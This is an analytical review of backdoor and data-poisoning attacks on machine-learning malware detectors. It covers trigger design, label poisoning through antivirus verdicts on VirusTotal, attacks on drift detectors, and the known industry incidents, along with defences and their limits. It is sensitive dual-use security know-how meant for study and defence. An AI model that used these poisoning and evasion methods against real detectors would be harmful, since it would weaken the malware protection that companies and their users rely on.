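Antivirus companies collect files from public scanning services, from the antivirus programs on customers' computers, and from honeypots, which are decoy machines set up to attract attacks (Yang, Chen and colleagues, *Jigsaw Puzzle*, 2022). Many also rely on shared threat feeds. *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) describes how the platforms behind these feeds accept files from any user, run a pool of antivirus programs on each one, and pass the files on with the resulting labels. The company may add a small set of files it has vetted itself before it retrains its classifier.

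A malware classifier needs examples of harmless files as well as malware, so a company training one has reason to keep the harmless files it receives. According to Severi and colleagues, good detection takes tens to hundreds of millions of labelled files, and harmless software is especially hard to cover because it includes custom programs, many versions of popular ones, and the output of different compilers. A classifier may flag kinds of harmless program that were missing from its training data, as Canale's classifier did.

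The attacker does not control the antivirus programs that assign the labels. But a harmless program is still harmless after the attacker changes its version number or adds unused data, so the antivirus programs will normally label it benign. This is clean-label poisoning, as in the attack on SpamBayes. The next part covers attacks that flip the antivirus labels.

### Finding a mark that pushes the verdict towards "benign"

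Severi and colleagues were among the first to plant backdoors in malware classifiers through submitted files. The trigger is a set of feature values that the attacker chooses. The attacker submits harmless programs with these values, and the company retrains its classifier on them. The attacker then gives malware the same values so that the classifier will label it harmless.

The researchers chose the features using SHAP, a method that explains a classifier's output by dividing a file's score among the file's features. The amounts are positive for features that push towards "malware" and negative for those that push towards "benign". They add up to the score in log-odds, a scale on which 0 means an even chance. Suppose a malicious file scores 3, or a 95% probability of malware. If retraining makes the trigger contribute −4, the same file with the trigger scores −1, or 27%, and evades detection.

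The researchers tried two trigger designs. A conspicuous trigger sets the most influential features to values that are rare or have little effect on the classification in either direction. Once three or four features are set this way, no other file in the data has the same combination, so nothing contradicts the attacker's examples. Rare words were easy to poison in SpamBayes for the same reason. A blended trigger copies a combination of values already shared by real harmless files, sometimes thousands of them. It is harder to notice but usually weaker.

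The main tests used EMBER, a public collection of features from 1.1 million Windows files, with 600,000 labelled files for training. The researchers counted only malware that the classifier had caught before the attack. When 6,000 harmless files, 1% of the training set, contained a conspicuous trigger of eight features, a LightGBM classifier missed 97% of malware carrying the trigger. With 1,500 such files, it still missed 69%. Its accuracy on ordinary files changed by less than 0.1 percentage points on average, so a normal release test would not have revealed the attack.

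The attack needed a larger trigger against a neural network. With 1% of the training data poisoned, the network missed 95% of malware carrying a blended trigger of 32 features, and 99% when the trigger had 128.

### What survives in a working program

These attackers could set any feature to any value found in harmless files, which is impossible in a real program. Most EMBER features are hashed, which combines many properties of a file into a few counts, so an attacker cannot easily make a file that produces a particular count. Only 35 features can be edited directly. Some of those depend on one another, so Severi and colleagues kept 17, such as the file's size, timestamp and several version numbers.

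They built a tool to make the changes and tried it on 100 harmless and 100 malicious programs. Using the trigger designed for LightGBM, the tool successfully modified 75 of the harmless programs, and all 75 still behaved harmlessly in a test environment. Only 47 of the malicious programs could be given the trigger and still behave maliciously. Most failures happened because the file was already larger than the size the trigger required. An attacker writing new malware could plan for this, but someone reusing old malware would lose about half of it.

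The 17-feature attack was weaker. At 1% poison, in the tests of defences described below, LightGBM missed 44% of malware with a conspicuous trigger and 17% of malware with a blended one. When the researchers repeated the attack on other types of file, a classifier for PDF documents missed 79% of marked malware at 1.5% poison, and one for Android apps missed 57% at 2%.

### How much the attacker has to know

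The attack remained effective without access to the model. When the attacker could edit any feature but had to design the trigger on a surrogate neural network, LightGBM's accuracy on malware carrying the trigger fell by about 82 percentage points at a 1% poisoning rate. An attacker with the same type of model as the target but only a fifth of the training data did almost as well as one with all the data.

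When the attacker could change only the 17 editable features, triggers built with a surrogate model got 45% of marked malware past LightGBM and 43% past the neural network. An attacker who could only send files to LightGBM and read the results got 55% through. Severi and colleagues call this attacker slightly weaker than one with full access, but their full-access attack got less than 55% through in the defence tests, so results probably vary a good deal between triggers. The weakest attacker, who had a surrogate model, a fifth of the data, the 17 features and a blended trigger, lowered accuracy by about 11 percentage points at a 1% poisoning rate and 40 points at 4%.

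All of these attackers knew which features the classifier used. EMBER's feature list is public, but a company's may not be, and the researchers name this as a limitation. Not knowing the target model mattered less here than in the face recognition attacks, where it was a serious obstacle. This may be because the surrogate and the target both started from the same list of features.

### Filters that catch the strong trigger and miss the weak one

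Severi and colleagues tried three ways of removing the poison before training. An isolation forest looks for files that a few random splits of the data can separate from the rest. Spectral signatures look for files that stand out along the direction in which the data varies most. The third method groups similar files into clusters and removes files from suspiciously tight ones. These are the results for LightGBM with 6,000 poisoned files:

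| Defence | Conspicuous trigger: poison removed | Harmless files lost | Blended trigger: poison removed | Harmless files lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Isolation forest | 6,000 | 11,480 | 204 | 8,927 |
| Spectral signatures | 961 | 44,999 | 328 | 45,000 |
| Clustering | 3,372 | 93,430 | 1,607 | 115,282 |

After the isolation forest filtered the training set, LightGBM missed less than 1% of malware with the conspicuous trigger. The filter also removed 11,480 harmless files, about 4% of those in the training set, which seems an acceptable loss. It barely affected the blended trigger, which got 16% of malware past LightGBM, down from 17% without the filter.

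The defenders also had the advantage of knowing that the attacker would use influential features, so they searched only the 32 most important ones. When the isolation forest searched all the features, it found about 1% of the poisoned files.

### Jigsaw Puzzle protects one author's malware

Another approach is to inspect the trained model instead of the files. MNTD, an existing detection method, trains thousands of small models, half of them with random backdoors, then trains a classifier to tell the two groups apart. Yang, Chen and colleagues tested it on models poisoned at a rate of 4% with Severi and colleagues' blended trigger. It scored 0.919 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

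The Jigsaw Puzzle paper suggests that the backdoor was easy to find because it protected any malware with the trigger, even though a malware author has little reason to help competitors. The paper's attack searches for a trigger that works only in combination with features that one author's programs already share. The search rewards triggers that get that author's malware past the classifier and penalizes those that also work for other malware.

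The test data consisted of 149,534 Android apps from 2015 and 2016, including 14,775 malicious ones from 400 families. A family is a group of related malware, and here it stood for one author's work. The poisoning rate was 0.1%, or about 100 harmless apps. These are five of the ten families tested, again counting only malware that the clean classifier caught:

| Protected family | Its marked malware missed | Other marked malware missed |
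| --- | --- | --- |
| Mobisec | 98% | 23% |
| Leadbolt | 93% | 9% |
| Tencentprotect | 95% | 50% |
| Cussul | 92% | 66% |
| Airpush | 74% | 12% |

The backdoor was far from exclusive to the chosen family when that family was Cussul or Tencentprotect, whose programs have much in common with other malware. MNTD still could not find it, scoring between 0.52 and 0.55 on the three families tested in detail, compared with 0.96 for an ordinary backdoor in the same kind of classifier.

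These first results are for an attacker who has the full training set and the right model design. When the attacker had only a tenth of the data, the success rate fell to 75% for Leadbolt and 49% for Tencentprotect but stayed at 95% for Mobisec. Using a neural network of the wrong size made little difference. The researchers also put the trigger into app code by transplanting pieces of harmless apps, which also added unwanted features. The attack still got 79% to 93% of the protected malware through.

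A company may already have older samples from the same author, but when the researchers added two-thirds of the family's unmarked malware, correctly labelled, to the training set, the attack still worked at least 88% of the time. Marked samples would probably weaken the backdoor more, because they contradict it directly. The attacker's advantage may therefore last only until an analyst finds a few marked samples and the company retrains on them.

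Yang, Chen and colleagues suggest checking a model for backdoors one malware family at a time, but a malware author could get around this by splitting a family into smaller groups, each with its own trigger. They also suggest removing features that distinguish one family from another, which would make it harder to restrict a trigger to a single family. An attacker could still plant a backdoor, but it would be less selective and therefore easier to detect.

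### Later attacks choose or build better files to poison

Both attacks are now several years old, and later work has made the tradeoff between strength and stealth much less favourable to defenders. Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors*, repeated the attack on Severi and colleagues' kind of classifier in October 2026. They kept the trigger's features fixed and varied only the values. They also compared poisoning randomly chosen harmless files with poisoning harmless files that resemble malware. These are some of their results on the 2018 edition of EMBER, with 1% poison and 17 editable features:

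| Trigger values | Harmless files poisoned | Marked malware missed | Poison found by isolation forest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rare | Random | 78% | 100% |
| Rare | Malware-like | 98% | 100% |
| Blended | Random | 47% | 0.1% |
| Blended | Malware-like | 87% | 0% |
| High but not extreme | Random | 46% | 26% |
| High but not extreme | Malware-like | 94% | 6% |

The share of malware missed was measured before any filtering, so the rare values would be much less useful against a company that used the isolation forest. The blended trigger, which was the weak option in 2020, now gets most malware through with its poison undetected. The choice of which files to poison mattered even more on 64-bit Windows files from EMBER's 2024 edition, where rare values got 16% of marked malware through when the poisoned files were random and 99% when they resembled malware.

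A likely explanation is that in a typical harmless file, many features already point to "benign", so the classifier can get the label right without the trigger. If the other features point to "malware" but the label is "benign", the trigger is the most useful clue. Utomo and colleagues changed only lists of feature values, not working programs, so the attack may succeed less often with real files.

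An attacker can also make harmless programs look malicious instead of searching for ones that already do. In *RAMP*, Xin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) alter a harmless program until the current detector becomes less confident that it is benign, then add the trigger. The detector they target reads raw bytes, and its operator fine-tunes it on new files instead of retraining it from scratch. The attacker doesn't know the detector's design but can submit files before the update and see how malicious the detector rates them.

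Xin and colleagues report that this method greatly improves the attack, especially when there is little poison, and that outside antivirus programs still classified the altered files as benign. The attacker no longer needs to know a feature list, a requirement that was the main limitation of the 2020 attack, but has to query the detector many times and needs a numerical score, while many products return only a verdict.

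Some defenders now try to repair the model after training. *PBP* (2024) proposes further training to remove a backdoor that protects either one malware family or all malware. It notes that earlier repairs of this kind had not been tested enough at low poisoning rates, which are the easiest for an outsider to reach.

### Adding disguised files without a trigger

Poisoning can also happen without a backdoor. Attackers already alter malware to evade detectors, and companies collect the altered files and train on them. In *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (2025), Kozák and Jureček studied how such files affect the next model. They used automatic tools to disguise malware as harmless software, and reversed the same tools to make harmless programs look malicious. They then replaced some ordinary training files with disguised files of the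 same class, so the labels were apparently still correct.

One experiment trained a LightGBM classifier on 30,000 files with 10% contamination, which seems to mean a tenth of one class, or 1,500 files. At a threshold that flags 1% of harmless files, the classifier caught 83.9% of malware when the contamination was disguised harmless programs and 86.1% when it was disguised malware. Disguised harmless programs did more damage at every threshold tested. This fits the explanation for the stronger backdoors, since training on harmless files that look malicious makes the classifier give less weight to signs of malware.

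But the effect was small. In a separate test with 2,000 training files, each tool's output moved the detection rate from 62.4% to between 59.6% and 63.8%, so some of the output slightly improved detection. The 62.4% baseline is poor, and most of the tools' disguises were designed for a different type of classifier. Correctly labelled files without a trigger seem to be a weak way to attack a detector in general.

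### When some of the disguised malware gets the wrong label

Disguised malware becomes far more harmful if the source of the training labels marks it as benign. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (Košťál and Jureček, May 2026) studies a hypothetical company that uses one classifier to label new files and trains another on the result. The variable τ (tau) is the share of the added malware that the first classifier wrongly labels benign. At τ = 0, every added file has the correct label, and the new classifier gets extra training in recognizing disguised malware. At τ = 1, every added file is labelled benign, which is the strongest poisoning possible with those files.

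The researchers made the disguised files with five tools and set τ themselves, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. They varied the added files' share of the training data from 0.1% to 20%. This gave 99 classifiers for each of two malware collections, one sorted by family and the other by type, such as spyware or trojans. They measured the evasion rate, the share of other disguised malware that each classifier called benign:

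| Added malware labelled benign (τ) | Collection sorted by family | Collection sorted by type |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No files added | 26.1% | 72.9% |
| 0 or 0.1 | Lower | Lower |
| 0.2 | Higher | Lower |
| 0.3 | Higher | Lower for some amounts |
| 0.4 to 1 | Higher | Higher |

In the family collection, fully mislabelled files making up 0.5% of the training data raised the evasion rate from 26.1% to 92.8%, while the classifier's F1 score on ordinary files stayed at 99.60. All 99 classifiers for that collection scored at least 98.9, so an operator who tested only on ordinary malware would have no reason to hold any of them back.

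The evasion rate depended more on the ratio of wrong to right labels than on the number of wrong ones. It fell when the added files made up 20% of the training data and τ was 0.1, even though mislabelled malware was 2% of the total. It rose when the added files made up 0.1%, τ was 0.2 and mislabelled malware was only 0.02% of the total, because there were too few correctly labelled files to outweigh the wrong ones.

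The classifier's threshold may explain why it starts missing malware when only a fifth of the labels are wrong. Elsewhere in the study, Košťál and Jureček limit false alarms by counting a file as malware only if its score, which runs from 0 to 1, is at least 0.871. If they used a similar threshold here, malware could pass even when most similar training files were labeled correctly. With four out of five labeled malware, a well-fitted classifier would give a new file a score of about 0.8 and miss it. With nine out of ten, the score would be about 0.9 and the classifier would catch it.

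In practice, τ depends on the labelling program. The study cites one disguising tool that fooled the EMBER classifier 54% of the time but commercial antivirus programs only 2% of the time on average. Another tool reportedly fooled two commercial products 93% and 99% of the time when used to attack them directly. An attacker therefore needs some knowledge of the label source but none of the classifier that learns from it.

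The jump to 92.8% is probably larger than a typical company would see. The family collection covers only 17 families with many similar files, and a classifier trained on it caught 27.5% of the malware in the other collection. The test files also came from the same tools as the poison. The type collection is more varied, but its evasion rate was already 72.9% before poisoning, so poisoning had less room to raise it.

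### Attacking the choice of files for analysts

Human analysts could correct such labels, but many proposed systems show them only the files that a drift detector flags as unfamiliar. *Combating Concept Drift with Explanatory Detection and Adaptation for Android Malware Classification* (2024) lists poisoning as a concern for such systems. It also cites research in which an existing drift detector unexpectedly caught disguised malware. Outside malware detection, *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities* (2025) adapts clean-label backdoors to systems that choose which examples a person should label.

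In August 2026, Yang, Lie and Papernot attacked a drift detector and a malware classifier together. An attack succeeded only if the classifier labeled the malware benign and the malware stayed off the analyst's list, which usually held 500 files. The researchers used Android apps and BODMAS, a collection of Windows files that *Trident* describes as a standard benchmark for drift because it records when each file first appeared.

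They tested two drift detectors. CADE uses a neural network to turn each file into a point, with files of the same class close together. If d is a file's distance from the centre of a class, m is the median distance for training files in that class and b is a constant, its anomaly score for the class is

|d − m| / (b × m).

CADE computes this score for both classes and keeps the lower one, so a file counts as unfamiliar only if it fits neither class. The list consists of the files with the highest scores.

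Transcendent compares each file with the boundary between the classes. For each class, it finds the share of training files that fit the class no better than the new file. It then multiplies the share for the predicted class by one minus the share for the other class. A file classified as benign, with shares of 0.8 for "benign" and 0.1 for "malware", scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. One with shares of 0.05 and 0.1 scores 0.045 and is much more likely to go to the analyst.

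### Why a bigger disguise can attract attention

The attacker in this study knows 10% of the original training files, trains surrogate models on them, and computes one set of changes to apply to all malware. The changes can only increase feature values, because adding to a program is less likely to break it than removing from it. In Windows files, the attacker can change only 17 of 2,381 features.

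Against the classifier alone, larger changes to the malware worked better. Changes designed on a surrogate classifier got 78% of Windows malware through at the smallest size tested and 100% at the two largest. When CADE also checked the files, making large changes even larger could lower the overall success rate, because the malware then had feature values unlike anything in the training set. The classifier labeled it benign, but CADE flagged it for the analyst.

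Suppose all files lie along a line, with typical harmless files about 1 unit from a centre at 0, malware near 10 and the boundary at 5. Malware moved to 1 looks ordinary to both detectors. If it is moved to −4, Transcendent classifies it as safely benign because it is even further from the boundary, but CADE flags it as suspicious because it is four times as far from the centre as a typical harmless file. In the experiments, large changes designed only to fool a classifier worked better against Transcendent than against CADE. An attacker who doesn't know which detector the company uses could easily choose a change that fails against it.

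### How poisoning changes what counts as unfamiliar

In the poisoning attack, the attacker adds the same changes to harmless files as a trigger and submits the files. This time the files have to look unfamiliar to get into the training set. The company then retrains both the classifier and the drift detector, which should learn that the trigger is normal in harmless software. Malware with the trigger would then look familiar and stay off the list.

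The classifier half of this plan worked. The table compares the malware that got past the classifier with and without poisoning, for changes designed on a surrogate classifier:

| Files and size of the changes | Disguise alone | Disguise plus poisoning | Poisoned files added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Windows, smallest | 77.7% | 85.5% | 1,000 |
| Windows, largest | 100% | 100% | 1,000 |
| Android, up to 50 features | 72.1% | 87.8% | 4,000 |
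| Android, up to 500 features | 98.9% | 99.98% | 4,000 |

Poisoning added 8 to 16 percentage points when the disguise was small. A large disguise left little for poisoning to add, so an attacker might reasonably skip that step.

Against the drift detectors, adding more poisoned files sometimes made the attack less successful. In one version of CADE trained on Windows files, raising the number of poisoned files from 100 to 1,000 increased the average distance between files with the trigger and the centre of the benign class from 1.15 to 2.33. The average anomaly score of these files rose from 504 to 1,016. Yang, Lie and Papernot explain that CADE's network has to keep enough detail about each file to reconstruct it. There is little room near the centre, so as the number of poisoned files grows, the network moves them outwards to keep them distinct.

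This version of CADE described each file with eight numbers. When the researchers used 128 numbers, the same increase in poison moved the Windows files slightly closer to the centre, from a distance of 0.63 to 0.59. With Android apps, which have far more features, the distance grew even in the larger network. A company could not rely on this accidental protection, because it depends on the data, the network's size and the attacker's surrogate.

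### If every added file comes from the attacker

To isolate the effect of poisoning, Yang, Lie and Papernot assume that all the files added at retraining are the attacker's. In practice, the attacker's files would compete for places in the training set with new software and malware from everyone else. If they took 50 of 500 places, poison would make up about 0.14% of the Windows training set, which holds about 35,000 files after balancing. The Windows experiments added 100 to 1,000 poisoned files, or up to 2.8% of the set. The number of poisoned Android apps, 4,000, nearly equals the 4,103 apps that arrived in the whole test month.

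The assumption therefore overstates how much poison an outsider could add to the training data, and it leaves out unpoisoned files that might counteract the poison. The success rates against the classifier are best read as upper estimates, although the attack on Windows files worked with only 100 poisoned files. For CADE, the assumption could make the attack look either stronger or weaker than it would be in practice. Extra poison sometimes pushed marked malware back onto the analyst's list, so an attacker who could add less poison might do better than the one in the experiment.

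An attacker who filled most of an analyst's list would also cause harm that these success rates do not measure. If 400 of the 500 files the analyst can examine in a month are harmless programs made to look strange, only 100 other files can be examined, and new malware from unrelated authors may be missed.

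## Antivirus verdicts used as training labels

Košťál and Jureček chose how many wrong labels went into their training data, but a real attacker has to get the label source to make the mistakes. If that source is a group of antivirus programs, the attacker can often install the same programs and test a file on them before sending it anywhere.

### How VirusTotal turns many verdicts into one label

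VirusTotal, the scanning service that Haque and colleagues used to label their apps, checks each file with more than 70 antivirus engines. Subscribers to its data feeds can download files that other people uploaded, along with the engines' verdicts. *Trust Under Siege* (Lan, Demetrio and colleagues, 2025) reports that people who build training sets usually label a file malicious if the number of engines that flag it passes a threshold.

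*Weaponizing Ground Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that EMBER, the collection of Windows files used in much backdoor research, got its labels from VirusTotal results. BODMAS took most of its family labels from the verdicts of several antivirus companies. SOREL-20M, another large collection of Windows files, based its labels on a combination of several security sources.

Haque and colleagues label an app benign if no antivirus engine detects it and malicious if at least four do. An attacker who wants a harmless app labelled as malware therefore has to trigger four of about 70 engines, while an attacker who wants malware labelled benign has to fool all of them.

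An attacker who manages either can change a label in strangers' training sets. VirusTotal's operators did not intend this use. Securelist's *Cascading false positives*, a joint note by researchers at Kaspersky and its competitor ESET, says that Hispasec, which ran VirusTotal at the time, never endorsed the service as a way to validate samples.

### Kaspersky's test of copied verdicts

In 2009 a German computer magazine created a harmless file, asked Kaspersky to add a false detection for it, and uploaded it to VirusTotal. Some months later, more than 20 engines flagged the file. Securelist's *On the way to better testing* describes how Kaspersky soon repeated the test with 20 harmless files. Kaspersky added false detections for ten of them and uploaded all 20 to VirusTotal again over the next few days. After ten days, up to 14 other companies flagged the ten files. Kaspersky presented the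 result to journalists in Moscow in January 2010 and gave them the files.

The company admitted that some of these detections probably came from other products' overly aggressive rules rather than copying. It did not say how many companies flagged the ten files that it had not, which would have helped separate the two causes. WeLiveSecurity's *Kaspersky Virus Total and unacceptable shortcuts* (2010), by ESET's researchers, objected that several companies had flagged only one or two of the files. One product's online scanner had merely called them "suspicious". Even so, more than 20 engines probably would not have flagged the magazine's harmless file unless some had copied the verdict.

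Dr.Web, Kaspersky's main competitor in Russia, ran a similar test. Its chief executive, Boris Sharov, told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) that the company had sent a testing laboratory two slightly modified clean files and said they were harmless. Seven products flagged the files at first, and half of all products did a week later, although Dr.Web had never flagged them.

### The 2013 attack on Microsoft

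On March 7, 2013, Microsoft's antivirus program began flagging a Brother printer installer, an Epson program and a small utility as malware. *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation* (Jia and Batchelder, 2013) reports that the error affected hundreds of thousands of customers and that Microsoft corrected it within eight hours. A day earlier, someone had fed Microsoft's automated systems hundreds of harmless files containing fragments of the patterns that antivirus companies use to detect malware.

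Batchelder and Jia (2013), both from Microsoft, say in the slides for their talk *Immunity from antimalware automation attacks* that about 300 doctored files arrived through VirusTotal by way of Tor, a network that hides where data comes from. Many companies passed the files on and wrote detections for them. Microsoft's system classified them as disguised malware and generated a signature that matched the harmless part of the program, so it also matched the real printer software.

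This system wrote signatures instead of training a classifier, as did the worm detector Autograph, which also learned to block legitimate data. It still learned from strangers' files and relied on other engines' verdicts about them. About 2,000 more files began arriving in late April, this time junk containing fragments of signatures. In August, AV-Test, a laboratory that compares antivirus products, was using a collection that included two of the doctored files. Microsoft did not identify the attacker.

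### The allegations against Kaspersky

In August 2015, Reuters published allegations by two anonymous former Kaspersky employees. They said that for more than ten years, and most actively from 2009 to 2013, the company had tricked competitors, including Microsoft, AVG and Avast, into flagging harmless files. In their account, engineers added bad code to common programs and sent the results to VirusTotal anonymously. They also said co-founder Eugene Kaspersky had ordered some of the attacks, partly to punish smaller companies for copying.

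Kaspersky Lab (2015) said it had never run such a campaign and called the accusations "meritless and simply false". It described the 2010 test as a one-time experiment with files that could not have caused harmful false alarms, because nobody used them. It also said an unknown source had attacked it in the same way in 2012. Two weeks later, when Reuters asked about some emails, Kaspersky Lab said the emails might not be genuine and repeated its denial.

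The allegations remain unproven. The former employees gave no detailed account of any particular attack, and Reuters had no evidence linking Kaspersky to the printer incident. The method the former employees described closely resembles the one used against Microsoft, but by 2013 anyone in the industry could have known from Kaspersky's publicity that companies copied verdicts. Sharov also doubted that Kaspersky had deliberately attacked another company.

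There is good evidence that such attacks took place, whoever was responsible. Avast's chief operating officer told Reuters that employees had found many doctored network drivers. AVG's former chief technology officer said that waves of bad samples arrived about four times a year for roughly four years, ending in early 2013.

### The ransomware variants in MITRE's database

ATLAS, a database of attacks on AI systems kept by the US nonprofit MITRE, lists a different incident as "VirusTotal Poisoning". According to the copy of the entry in PromptRiskDB's *VirusTotal Poisoning*, researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual increase in reports of one ransomware family. They found that many nearly identical samples had reached a popular sharing platform within a short time.

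AVID (2023), a database of weaknesses in AI systems, adds that someone had used a program to rewrite one file into many variants. Some of the variants did not run but were still labeled as members of the ransomware family. A classifier trained on them would learn to classify broken files as ransomware. AVID lists VirusTotal as the affected system but no classifier that got worse, so the case is better evidence of polluted data than of a poisoned model. The person responsible may only have been testing which changes the antivirus engines would detect.

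### Why a few bytes can change the label but not the features

In these incidents, people added material to files until antivirus engines flagged them. Yang, Wang and colleagues developed a more systematic attack, Bi-Iocane, which can change a label from benign to malicious or the reverse. It exploits a difference between the programs that supply the labels and the classifiers that learn from them.

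Antivirus engines still rely heavily on signatures, so a verdict may depend on whether a file contains one short sequence of bytes. A learned classifier usually combines evidence from the whole file. Suppose an attacker changes ten bytes of a million-byte program. If those bytes include part of a signature, the engine may no longer recognize the program. If the classifier uses the frequency of each byte value, no frequency can change by more than 0.001 percentage points.

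The attacker first alters a copy of the target until the antivirus engines change their verdict. If the target is malware, the attacker damages the parts that the engines detect, and if it is a harmless program, the attacker inserts fragments that the engines treat as signs of malware. The attacker then uploads many slightly different versions of the altered copy. A classifier that is trained on these files learns from dozens of near-copies of the target with the wrong label, so it may misclassify the unaltered original.

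The attacker needs no knowledge of the classifier but has to test files on the engines many times.

The researchers tested 13 engines separately. On average, they changed the verdict on 91% of malware to benign, with the lowest rate, 83%, for Microsoft Defender. The average change to a file was equivalent to about nine bytes per megabyte. They also made ten of the engines flag harmless programs as malware, with an average success rate of 86%. The average across all 13 engines is about 66% if the three failures count as zero.

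### Sixty targets and eight detectors

The main experiment used 30 malicious and 30 harmless Windows programs as targets. The researchers trained eight detectors, which between them used six kinds of features, including raw bytes, program structure and pictures made from a file's contents. They took the labels either from Microsoft Defender alone or from all 13 engines, in which case a file counted as benign only if every engine agreed. An attack succeeded if the retrained detector misjudged the original target:

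| Poisoned files per target | Poisoning rate per target | Success, Defender labels | Success, 13-engine labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.004% | 64.58% | 56.25% |
| 10 | 0.007% | 79.79% | 70.42% |
| 25 | 0.015% | 90.63% | 82.08% |
| 50 | 0.030% | 94.79% | 83.33% |
| 100 | 0.060% | 97.92% | 92.08% |

The 0.06% rate is for one target, but the researchers attacked all 60 at once. The paper gives a total of 3.711%, slightly more than the 3.6% expected from 60 targets at 0.06% each. All five totals in the paper fit 62 targets with one extra file each, as a share of the 168,749 clean training files. The other two targets are probably programs that the researchers also attacked individually. With 60 targets and 100 files each, the poison would be 3.4% of the combined training set. By either figure, about one training file in 30 came from the attacker.

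An attacker with a single target would need less. The researchers targeted the ransomware WannaCry and Kaspersky's scanning program in separate attacks. With about 100 poisoned files for each, all eight detectors misjudged both. With five files for each and labels from 13 engines, four of the eight detectors missed WannaCry and six flagged Kaspersky's program. Two programs are too few to give a reliable success rate, but they show that the attack can work without thousands of other poisoned files in the training set.

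The detectors' average F1 score on clean files fell by at most 0.15 points from 97.43, and the largest drop for any one detector was 0.54 points. An ordinary release test would be unlikely to reveal the attack, because 60 targets are only about 0.12% of the roughly 48,000 test files.

Six defences against poisoning also made little difference. Five of them removed the most suspicious 5% of files in each class, which was more than the total number of poisoned files, so a perfect filter could have removed them all. The strongest defence, which looks for files with an unusual training loss, reduced the attack's average success rate under 13-engine labels from 92.08% to 82.14%. The second figure seems to leave out one of the eight detectors, and including it gives 82.9%. Results varied a lot between detectors: the same filter cut success against one image-based detector from 100% to 55%, while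 several defences made the attack on one raw-byte detector more successful.

These filters look for poisoned files that stand out from the rest of their class. Bi-Iocane's files are hard to find this way because they closely resemble ordinary programs. They also resemble one another, which a defender can exploit.

### What the live VirusTotal test confirmed

The researchers uploaded the original and altered versions of 30 harmless programs and 30 malicious ones to VirusTotal:

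| Programs | Average detections before | Average detections after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmless | 0 | 25.90 |
| Malicious | 52.40 | 29.43 |

An average of nearly 26 detections is far above the usual thresholds, so a dataset builder would probably label most of the altered harmless programs as malware. The researchers do not say how many of the 30 programs passed any particular threshold. The test confirms that attackers can get false labels for harmless programs from a real service, but not that anyone would train on those labels.

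The altered malware lost 23 detections on average but still had more than 29. A dataset builder who labels a file benign only if few or no engines detect it would still correctly label these files malware. The main experiment's high success rate in hiding malware therefore applies to a company that relies on one engine or a small group of engines.

Yang, Wang and colleagues estimate that covering about 70 engines would require changing 0.063% of a file, which would probably leave its features almost the same. The attack therefore seems possible, but an attacker would first have to find the right changes for every engine, including some available only through VirusTotal, which limits testing.

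The researchers had useful fragments for only ten antivirus engines, yet nearly 26 engines flagged the harmless programs. One likely reason is that antivirus companies license each other's engines, so a change that affects one product can affect several.

### AndroVenom depends on what the detector ignores

Lan and colleagues' attack, AndroVenom, came earlier and works only against harmless apps. It adds a small file to an Android app. The file never runs, but many antivirus engines recognize it as malicious and flag the whole app. It sits among resources such as images and screen layouts, which the three feature extractors in the study do not read. The classifier therefore receives the same features as before, but with the label "malware".

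The researchers uploaded 160 altered apps to VirusTotal. At least one engine flagged each app, and the average was 13 engines out of 62. As a control, they unpacked and rebuilt 20,284 apps without adding a malicious file, and no engine flagged any of them. VirusTotal deleted the 160 altered apps at the researchers' request.

To avoid polluting VirusTotal further, they simulated the effect on classifiers. First they gave randomly chosen harmless apps the wrong label. These are the results for classifiers that use an app's permissions, system calls and network addresses, with thresholds that flag 1% of harmless apps:

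| Poisoning rate | Malware caught by a linear classifier | By boosted decision trees | By a neural network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 92.4% | 96.5% | 90.3% |
| 1% | 91.4% | 96.0% | 88.3% |
| 5% | 86.5% | 95.1% | 77.7% |
| 20% | 57.3% | 91.3% | 46.7% |

This indiscriminate attack had little effect at a 1% poisoning rate. The neural network lost about 12 percentage points at a stricter threshold, but its results there varied by more than that between runs.

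The targeted attack needed much less poisoned data. The researchers added five near-copies of TikTok, labelled as malware, to a training set of about 33,000 apps, a poisoning rate of 0.015%. At the 1% threshold, four of the five classifiers then flagged the genuine TikTok in all ten runs, and the fifth, a neural network, flagged it in eight. At the 0.1% threshold, two of the five never flagged it.

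TikTok would be an unlikely victim in practice. Altering an app breaks its digital signature, so an antivirus company can keep a list of popular developers' genuine signatures and exempt the apps that carry them. Small developers, whose signatures may not be on the list, are more exposed.

AndroVenom stops working as designed if the detector also reads resource files, because the classifier can then attribute the label to the added file instead of the app. Bi-Iocane can work even when the detector reads the whole file, as long as the change is small compared with everything else the detector measures. This condition can also fail. With labels based on 13 engines, the attack succeeded on 96.7% of malware but only 87.5% of harmless programs. The researchers suspect that inserting fragments for many engines made the harmless programs less like the originals.

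### Would anyone collect the poisoned files?

Both studies added the poison directly to the training data. Yang, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a real company may check where files came from, remove duplicates, scan files again later or have people review them. It may also use only a sample of the files VirusTotal receives, so an attacker would have to upload many more copies than the experiments used. McAfee's researchers noticed the ransomware variants because so many similar files had arrived in a short time.

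The attack on Microsoft is the best evidence that companies collect such files. About 300 files that no customer had encountered spread to many companies within weeks, and some of those companies wrote detections for them. But this evidence is old, and by 2015 security executives were telling Reuters that companies had responded by becoming less willing to accept a competitor's verdict.

The assumption is more plausible for harmless programs than for malware. Lan and colleagues explain that researchers often take malware from VirusTotal but collect harmless apps from controlled sources such as Google's app store. A harmless program falsely labelled as malware could therefore enter the first group, but malware falsely labelled as benign would have no way into the second. Yang, Wang and colleagues did something similar, taking their harmless files from widely used commercial programs and from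 Windows. A company that did the same would not have collected the hidden malware in their experiment unless it also took benign files from VirusTotal.

### Waiting before accepting a label

A simple precaution is to wait a few weeks, scan each file again and use the later verdicts. This helps when an antivirus company makes a mistake and then corrects it, as Microsoft did within hours. A sudden change in a file's verdicts can also be a reason to inspect the file.

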